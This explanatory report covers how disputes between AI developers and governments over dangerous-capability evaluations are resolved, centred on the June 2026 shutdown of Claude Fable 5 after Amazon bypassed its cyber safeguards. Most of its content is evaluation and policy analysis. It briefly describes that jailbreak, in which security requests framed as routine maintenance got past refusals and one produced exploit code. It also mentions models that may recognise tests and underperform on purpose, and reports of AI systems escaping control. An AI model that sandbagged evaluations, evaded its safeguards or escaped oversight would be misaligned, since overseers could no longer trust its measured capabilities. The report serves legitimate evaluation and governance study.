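# Who settles disputes between AI developers and governments over dangerous-capability findings

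## How two competent testers can disagree about what a model can do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give serious help with a severe harm, such as a major cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon, or can carry out the harm itself. A dangerous-capability finding is the conclusion that it can. The companies that build the most advanced models run these evaluations before release. Governments run them too, chiefly through the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since been renamed and is now abbreviated CAISSI.

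A dangerous-capability finding can lead a company to add protections to a model or hold it back, and it can lead a government to force the company to do so. The two sides therefore have reason to fight over findings, as the US government and the developer Anthropic did in June 2026 over the model Claude Fable 5. Someone then has to decide who is right about the technical facts, which is harder when both sides are honest and competent, as they often are. Two careful teams can test the same model, report their results honestly, and still give answers that support opposite decisions.

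### From a threat to a decision

Testing begins with a threat model, which describes who might attempt the harm, which steps they would have to complete, and which of those steps stop them today. Testers then build tasks that stand in for the hard steps. UK AISI, for instance, uses a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Next, testers use prompts, tools, repeated attempts, and sometimes extra training to bring out what the model can do, a process called elicitation. They turn the model's performance into a score, and someone compares the score with a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a rule or company policy requires action.

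Two testers can diverge before running any tests because they choose different ways to gather evidence. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes a method that takes few resources, which is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. A method that takes more resources checks whether the model removes a particular bottleneck, such as novices' lack of laboratory skill. The most demanding method has people act out much of the threat, some with the model and some without.

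The decision usually has two stages. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes, developers first ask whether the model could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that developers add to prevent misuse. If it could, they ask whether deploying it with safeguards is acceptable. The first stage assesses capability, which is only the potential for harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for these evaluations, distinguishes this potential from realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filtering of the model's output.

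### Five questions inside one dispute

When one side calls a model dangerous and the other denies it, they may disagree about any of five things:

1. Does the result reproduce? This is a factual question.
2. Was the elicitation adequate? This is mixed.
3. How large is the capability gain, that is, how much more can a person do with the model than with tools already available? This is factual, once the parties fix the comparison.
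4. Does the gain cross the threshold? This is mixed.
5. What should anyone do about it? This is policy.

A test result is hard to reproduce unless the testers specify exactly what the test was. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) counts the access method, settings, tools and computing budget as part of what is being tested, so two laboratories with the same model may be testing different things. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a custom prompt from the developer. The same report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks. Fifteen days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score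 of 24% on the same benchmark. Nobody would restrict a model over that gap, but it gives a sense of how much a score can vary between competent testers.

Differences in elicitation produce much larger gaps. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls the work "part science, part craft" and cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Part of elicitation is setting how much computing a model may use on a task, which testers count in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably handle cyber tasks that take a human about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it could handle tasks that take about four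 hours. Larger budgets don't always help, since every model levelled off within its usual budget on a healthcare benchmark. Still, *Frontier Lag* (2026) seems right to argue that a capability claim with no account of its elicitation is a claim about one test configuration.

Two competent testers can disagree about how much elicitation is enough. The Frontier Model Forum ties the answer to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. A laboratory can measure what a given effort yields, but someone has to choose the adversary, and a tester with a foreign intelligence service in mind will push harder than one thinking of a lone novice. Yet even a novice can afford some large runs. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average.

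Developers usually call the capability gain "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids that word as its main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. The natural way to measure the gain is a controlled trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week, in-person trial. Its organisers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers off.

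A trial of this kind measures only the tasks in it, so the choice of tasks can change the result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The average score rose more than fivefold on one virology test, but on another, which asked for long-form answers, novices with the models did no better than those without them. The baseline can also change the result. If a freely downloadable model already gives the same help, a new model may add little to existing tools even though its absolute ability is alarming.

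Thresholds seldom include a number to compare the measured gain with. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), Amazon's cyber threshold refers to "material uplift" beyond publicly available tools, Anthropic's to the ability to "significantly enhance" destructive attacks, and Google DeepMind's to "sufficient uplift". The forum concedes that these terms require developers to use judgement, and that there is no settled standard for how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, interprets "material" as statistically significant and of meaningful size. Statistical tests can establish significance, but testers must still judge how much extra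 danger is meaningful.

People who agree on the other four questions can still disagree on the last. The makers of a defensive security tool and the operators of a power grid could accept every number in a report and want different things done. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) criticises reliance on restricting access to models. Its evidence is that a developer can't determine the limits of what others will get a model to do, and it acknowledges that this is also the best case for restricting access.

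### Five per cent or forty

Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack on 5% of single attempts. One laboratory runs it many times and reports a 5% success rate. Another asks whether an attacker with ten tries would get in. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

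The second laboratory reports 40%. Neither laboratory has made a mistake, but if the threshold is, say, 20%, the model is under it in one report and well over it in the other.

Which figure deserves more weight depends on the attack. Someone probing a company's software remotely can often fail nine times with little consequence and will know at once when the tenth try works. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders, the single-attempt figure is nearer the truth. The arithmetic also holds only if the 5% is the success rate on one task. If it is an average over a hundred tasks, five of which the model always solves and ninety-five of which it never solves, the score is still 5% after ten attempts.

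In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, ten attempts at The Last Ones, an attack on a simulated network. It completed the attack once, while the strongest models in earlier tests had succeeded six or seven times out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks once it has initial access. A tester who had run it only once would most likely have seen it fail. If its true success rate is 10%, repeating all ten attempts under the same conditions would produce no successes about a third of the time. The one success also doesn't settle whether the model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, because the simulated network has no active defenders, no penalty for tripping alarms, and a deliberately built attack path. Meta's first cyber threshold, by contrast, requires compromising a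 corporate environment protected to best-practice standards.

### Why absence is so hard to show

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, and a tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. These figures account only for chance and assume the method stays the same. A better prompt or a larger budget might have worked where all 59 attempts failed, which is why *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* treats a developer's measured capability as a lower bound.

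Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises the possibility that the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 dipped in biological uplift trials because the model recognised the trial and underperformed.

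Careful testers therefore report that they cannot rule a capability out. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) was "unable to rule out" that most of the models it examined belonged in its middle risk zone for biology and chemistry. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 for the same reason. A government can quote such a finding as a warning, while a developer can quote it as an admission that nobody has found anything. The developer is partly right, because gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes. The outcome then depends heavily on the burden of proof, meaning which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

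Apparent successes need checking too, because a model may have seen the answers in training or found a loophole in the test. A second team can inspect a recorded success step by step, but it has no comparable way to inspect a capability that never appeared.

### Safeguards on, safeguards off

Testers can measure what a model can do by turning its safeguards off, or what a member of the public can get out of it by leaving them on. To score the capabilities of US models, CAISI used versions with the outer layer of safeguards disabled, though the models kept their trained-in tendency to refuse. For its safeguard tests, it used the publicly available versions.

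Two competent testers can report very different scores for the same model if they treat refusals differently. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when a weaker model answered the questions Fable 5's filters blocked, and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Neither figure measures Fable 5's own ability, since the first includes another model's answers and the second treats blocked questions as ones Fable 5 couldn't answer.

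A government that tests a model without its safeguards and says it can write working exploits, and a developer that says its product will not, may both be correct. How well the government's result reflects the danger depends on jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past the safeguards. The result is a fair guide if jailbreaks take little effort and open up a wide range of harmful uses, but it overstates the danger if they are rare and narrow. This disagreement hardly arises for a downloadable model, because anyone who has the parameters can remove the safeguards.

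### Who stands on which side

In the familiar form of the dispute, the government finds more danger than the developer does, as happened between the US government and Anthropic over Fable 5. But developers also like to advertise, so they sometimes rate a model as more capable than the government does. DeepSeek's own figures placed its V4 Pro model about two months behind the leading American systems, while CAISI's May 2026 evaluation placed it about eight months behind. CAISI had first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up, and it had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing results. Most of the difference between the two estimates seems to come from which tests each side counted, since CAISI included private ones that DeepSeek could not have reported. This disagreement was about general ability, but a developer that has boasted of a model's skill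 will find it awkward to deny the same skill when a regulator calls it dangerous.

Sometimes an outside researcher or a rival company reports a finding to the government. The government then has to decide whether to adopt a result it didn't produce, and the outsider probably didn't have access to the developer's version of the model with safeguards turned off.

Testers from two governments can also disagree, or appear to. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind the frontier on short cyber tasks, while CAISI put it eight months behind. But CAISI's figure covers five domains, and UK AISI's covers only cyber. UK AISI also found the model further behind on simulated networks. When the two measured nearly the same thing, the cyber skill of GLM-5.2, both matched it to Claude Opus 4.6. If official laboratories appear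 to disagree, they may have chosen to measure different things, and someone should check for that before asking which of them is wrong.

### What an adjudicator needs

An adjudicator is a person or body, other than the two parties, whose conclusion on a disputed finding settles it or carries formal weight. An adjudicator first needs competence that a general scientific education doesn't provide. To judge whether testers adequately elicited a model's capabilities, the adjudicator must know how to elicit them, and for some threats must also understand weapons or intelligence. UK AISI considers the ability to use national-security information in tests one of the particular strengths of state evaluators.

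That strength is hard to reconcile with the second requirement, independence. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to separate the people who assess a model from the people who build it, and the same logic applies to a government. CAISI may do excellent work, but it is part of the Commerce Department and can't be formally neutral when the department is a party to the dispute.

The adjudicator also needs access to the model with its safeguards off, the records of the disputed runs, enough computing power to repeat them, and any evidence either side is keeping secret. Independent testers of Fable 5 did not have access to a version without safeguards. The adjudicator needs access to testers' material as well as developers'. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the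 questions for 30 days. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, calls for secure testing infrastructure that allows thorough evaluation while protecting developers' intellectual property.

The need for speed limits how thorough testing can be. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 assessment seven days after the model's release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish its parameters. Once the parameters were public, no one could have recalled the model. To publish that quickly, they ran a small set of tests and based their estimate of the model's overall cyber capability on a single benchmark. The biology trial needed eight weeks just for its work with participants. If an adjudicator takes a year to rule, the developer will already have replaced the model.

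The last requirement is authority. The parties must be obliged to act on the answer, or at least to explain why they haven't. This authority need not cover all five questions. A body can rule on whether a result reproduces and how large the gain is without having a mandate to decide how much risk a country should accept. The threshold question is harder to hand over, because "significant" will mean whatever the adjudicator decides unless the threshold includes a number.

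## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

No adjudicator existed when the US government and Anthropic disagreed over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Within about a day of learning of a flaw in the model's safeguards, senior officials concluded the model was a threat, and the Commerce Department forced it offline. The department lifted its order eighteen days later.

### Release, shutdown and return

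On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the company's strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was available to the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

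The government knew the release was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens a wide range of harmful uses. It is less clear whether officials approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source who said the government did not object. A Reuters report carried in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company had the government's approval.

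Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, heard that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy stressed he was worried about every company's leading models. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials.

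On the morning of Friday, June 12, Bessent met the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and others. In three calls that day, officials pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model. He asked for more time and information and made no commitment. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models worldwide.

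The department seems to have intended Anthropic to withdraw the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account in which Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him that Anthropic could no longer keep the model available.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the department cared mainly about who could use the model. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1.

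In return, as Frenkel and Swanson reported for the *New York Times*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), points out that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing the controls back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

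In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also committed to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share significant jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

### Two accounts of June 12

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version the next day. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". A senior official said the administration had imposed the controls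 only after "begging them for hours to work with us". Another official, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's response more than the flaw.

Anthropic and people close to it give a very different account. A source told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" with no further details. Anthropic said that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, one that opens few harmful uses. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

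The timeline resolves some of this conflict. According to a person close to Anthropic, officials first asked for Amodei around noon, more than five hours before the letter arrived. That left enough time for both a 90-minute ultimatum and several hours of persuasion. Nobody claims that Amodei agreed to take the model down, so the dispute over whether he "refused" is mostly about whether asking for evidence first counts as refusing.

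Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence is also limited to what the government handed over. The company already knew of the problem from Amazon, and it said the same evening that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order. It could not be sure that the report was all the government had, but it had some information on which to base its objections.

The officials' "proof" has a similar weakness. They may have meant only that the bypass worked, which Anthropic did not deny. Nobody has shown that it gave the public dangerous new abilities. It is also unclear whether the NSA repeated Amazon's work or only read its report, which would be a much weaker check. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that a US official later said the government had run its own tests, but it includes no results.

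### What the bypass produced

Amazon's researchers found that Fable 5 refused explicit requests for a security review but helped with some security work when they presented it as routine maintenance. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed outside description. It was written by Katie Moussouris, who runs the company and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. She wrote that the flaws in the tested code were either publicly known or deliberately planted, and that turning the model's output into scripts to test the repairs took several more manual steps. She considered all of this ordinary defensive work. Her reading is not wholly independent of Anthropic, which had given her the paper, but she staked her own reputation on it.

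In its first statement, Anthropic described the results as a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on June 30, when it published its comparison with other models. Exploit code is closer to an attack than a list of bugs is, so anyone who read only the first statement would have had a poor idea of what might have alarmed the officials, though the demonstration may have been as harmless as the company says.

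For the comparison, Anthropic tried to get the same results from weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. On the single exploit demonstration, Anthropic names eight models, and all eight reproduced it:

- five of its own older or smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
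- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

This is strong evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing out of Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. If even Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, can write the exploit, it is no reason to fear Fable 5 in particular. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, and outsiders couldn't repeat them without Amazon's paper. SC Media reported that an open letter from cybersecurity leaders made the same argument about other models. The letter eventually drew more than a hundred signatures, but Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read the paper, so the letter adds less evidence than readers might assume from the number of names.

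The comparison also doesn't show whether the same bypass could have produced something worse. Mowshowitz, who thinks the order was absurd, explains this objection with an analogy: if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only flowers, the problem is still that it got out. He doesn't think the objection applies here, and he proposes an experiment to check. Testers would attack real, unrepaired software containing a flaw that Mythos has found and exploited but that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without being told where the flaw is, some testers would use Fable 5 with the bypass and others would use the two weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the bypass would add nothing that matters. This is a much better test than either side's public evidence, but neither side is known to have run it.

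Anthropic eventually blocked the behaviour. It trained a new classifier that it says stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. That figure covers one technique and is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If 1% of independent attempts succeed, someone who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic responds that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors use of the model to catch successful attacks.

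The new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse at defence, while Sacks had said the problem should be easy to resolve. Both were partly right, since the fix took less than three weeks but causes more false alarms for ordinary programmers.

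### Where the parties actually disagreed

The two sides hardly disagreed about whether the result reproduces, which is the first of the five questions that can divide a developer from a government. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 had done what Amazon's researchers recorded.

The two sides disagreed more about elicitation. According to Fox Business, administration officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. That would be close to a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic said no tester had found one. If the officials were right, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covered a small and unrepresentative sample of what the bypass could do. But the officials have published nothing to support their claim, and Moussouris's description of the paper fits Anthropic's version better.

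The two sides disagreed most deeply about capability gain, because they measured it from different starting points. Anthropic compared what the bypass gave a user with what existing tools already offered, and found no gain. The officials compared the danger of the model behind the safeguards with that of everything else on the market. One of them told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. By that measure, a comparison with Haiku 4.5 is irrelevant, since an attacker who gets past Haiku's safeguards reaches only Haiku. Both measurements are legitimate, because the harm shown so far is a different quantity from the harm to expect if the safeguards fail completely. Relating the two requires finding out how much of the model's capability the bypass unlocks.

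There was no agreed threshold for deciding whether the gain was too large. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak would have to get through a band of safe material before reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic said Amazon's bypass fell within that band and called it minor. The government never said publicly how bad a jailbreak had to be before it would act. No developer knows how to build safeguards that nobody can bypass, but Herrera and Nolan write that officials were at one stage reported to be insisting on them.

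The parties openly disagreed on policy. Anthropic wrote that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. Sacks thought it was hard to call a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon anything but serious. Both sides agreed that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party two days before the order.

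### Finder, tester, judge and enforcer

Amazon, which found the flaw, had conflicting interests in the outcome. Herrera and Nolan put its investment in Anthropic at $13 billion or more, and it also supplies much of the company's computing. But it competes with Anthropic too, because it develops its own AI models, and Fortune (2026) called it a possible "frenemy". When the government shuts down the product, Amazon loses money as an investor but may gain customers as a rival. Its motives are therefore weak evidence about the finding. Outsiders could normally check the result instead, but in this case almost nobody outside the dispute could do so.

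The government's testers are harder to identify. Officials first pointed to the NSA. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members pressed him, he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the department, as S&P Global (2026) reported. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's specialists thought highly of safeguards that officials had treated as inadequate. Both views can be right, because a very strong safeguard may still be too weak for a very dangerous model, but nobody in government has given that explanation.

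According to a *Wall Street Journal* account summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, a group of senior officials decided to cut off access and President Trump then approved the decision. Lutnick enforced it. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place and said a letter of this kind did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, therefore had no formal chance to object.

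Hardly any of the material an outsider would need to judge the dispute is public. Bloomberg obtained and published the June 12 letter, but Amazon's paper, the NSA's assessment, the results of any government tests and the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments have stayed private. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick more or less the questions an adjudicator would have started with. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of those who had prepared them. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, and who would decide when access could return.

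### The case for haste and the case against the process

The argument for acting quickly begins with Anthropic's own statement that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added. On June 12 officials had a report of a flaw in those safeguards and no quick way to tell how serious it was. A needless shutdown costs money but can be reversed, unlike an attack on a bank or a power grid. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that this worry had a factual basis in the public record, though it calls a worldwide licence requirement on that basis unprecedented. Even Mowshowitz thinks the White House needs the power to pull a model in an emergency and should get some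 deference when it says there is one. He also thinks that, as a practical matter, Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down and argued afterwards.

The critics' best point is that the government used no procedure that could distinguish a real emergency from a false one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold, though the article accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight. The order also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved partners. A jailbreak of Fable 5 was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from the people using it to repair their software. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the authority plausible and the facts unclear,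 and a customer soon sued.

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Sacks said the administration wanted a flaw fixed. Another official, whom Transformer quotes from Axios, said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security apparatus was "hardened", which no change to Fable 5 could have achieved. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released, after Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. The administration had also been fighting the company for months over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that fight. He may be right, but the order is hard to defend against the suspicion that the jailbreak was an excuse, because there are so many possible motives and so little published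 evidence.

The case for haste seems good enough to justify a pause of a few days, even on the thin evidence officials had, but it gets much weaker after that. Anthropic had said from the first evening that other models could find the same flaws, and a competent laboratory with Amazon's paper and access to the models could have checked this quickly. Mowshowitz's experiment would have taken longer, but probably not eighteen days. Instead the two sides negotiated, and the controls ended once Anthropic had changed its safeguards and made its promises. When Lutnick was asked in September whether he trusted Amodei, he told Axios, "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

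## Who has the last word in the United States

A developer that disputes a federal finding today has to argue with the officials who made it, because no federal statute assigns the dispute to anyone else. In practice the Commerce Secretary decides, with White House support, and the developer can comply, negotiate or sue. The Fable 5 order shows what happens when a company resists. Other disputes probably end earlier and with less publicity, since officials can now object before a model's release, when the company has good reason to concede.

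### The unpublished framework

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, ten days before the Fable 5 order. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an op-ed by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, describes the June 2 order as asking developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critique from a liberal think tank, argues that the government has created such a requirement anyway.

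The details are in a framework that the administration reportedly finished in early August and declined to publish. Several senators wrote to ask about it, but in November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release anything (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore don't know which tests count, what result would make officials object, or what a developer can do if it thinks a result is wrong. The framework may well contain an appeal procedure, but if only the participants know what it says, nobody else can check whether officials follow it.

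The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how the arrangement works when a company cooperates. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26. It showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and at their request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" when he announced it. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

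OpenAI had nothing to appeal in those twelve days because it had received only a request. An order needs a legal basis and a stated reason, and a company can challenge either, but a request needs neither. In the explanation that the Center for American Progress quotes, OpenAI cites the government's request and no test result. The think tank argues that OpenAI had little choice two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline. That is plausible, but it is an inference about motive, and OpenAI may also have thought the request was reasonable.

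Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, makes the charge more strongly. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases support the complaint that the criteria are unspecified. Two cases are weak evidence that this happens regularly, but private requests would leave little public record.

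A company that refuses a request risks an order like the one in June. It could then challenge the order in court, where the judge would first consider whether the department had acted lawfully. The model's capabilities might come up only indirectly.

### The government's testers

The obvious place to send a technical disagreement is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has the expertise, and in June it apparently had a higher opinion of Fable 5's safeguards than the officials who shut the model down did. But its position has become less secure since then.

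In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress had begun asking why. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months. His predecessor had lasted days. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

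Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Nobody has pointed to a finding that the White House changed, so the criticism is so far about what could happen. The optimists' view is also reasonable, because if CAISSI's testers had been in the room on June 12, someone might have asked them whether Amazon's bypass gave attackers anything new.

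The end of publication seems worse for dispute resolution than the reporting line. Sceptical readers, and DeepSeek itself, could look for mistakes in CAISI's published account of how it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. Only people chosen by the government can see and check an unpublished assessment, and they may not include the company being assessed.

### Auditors that the companies hire

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. It contained four commitments but no dates. President Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News.

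The dates came on December 3, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. As Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports, each company agreed to do the following:

- by December 31, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
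- by January 31, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- by January 31, aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance

Each company chooses and hires its own auditor, so it presumably pays the auditor too, though the published commitments do not mention fees. They also set no deadline for the auditor to finish any work. The White House says the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That could mean almost anything from reading a company's paperwork to attacking its models.

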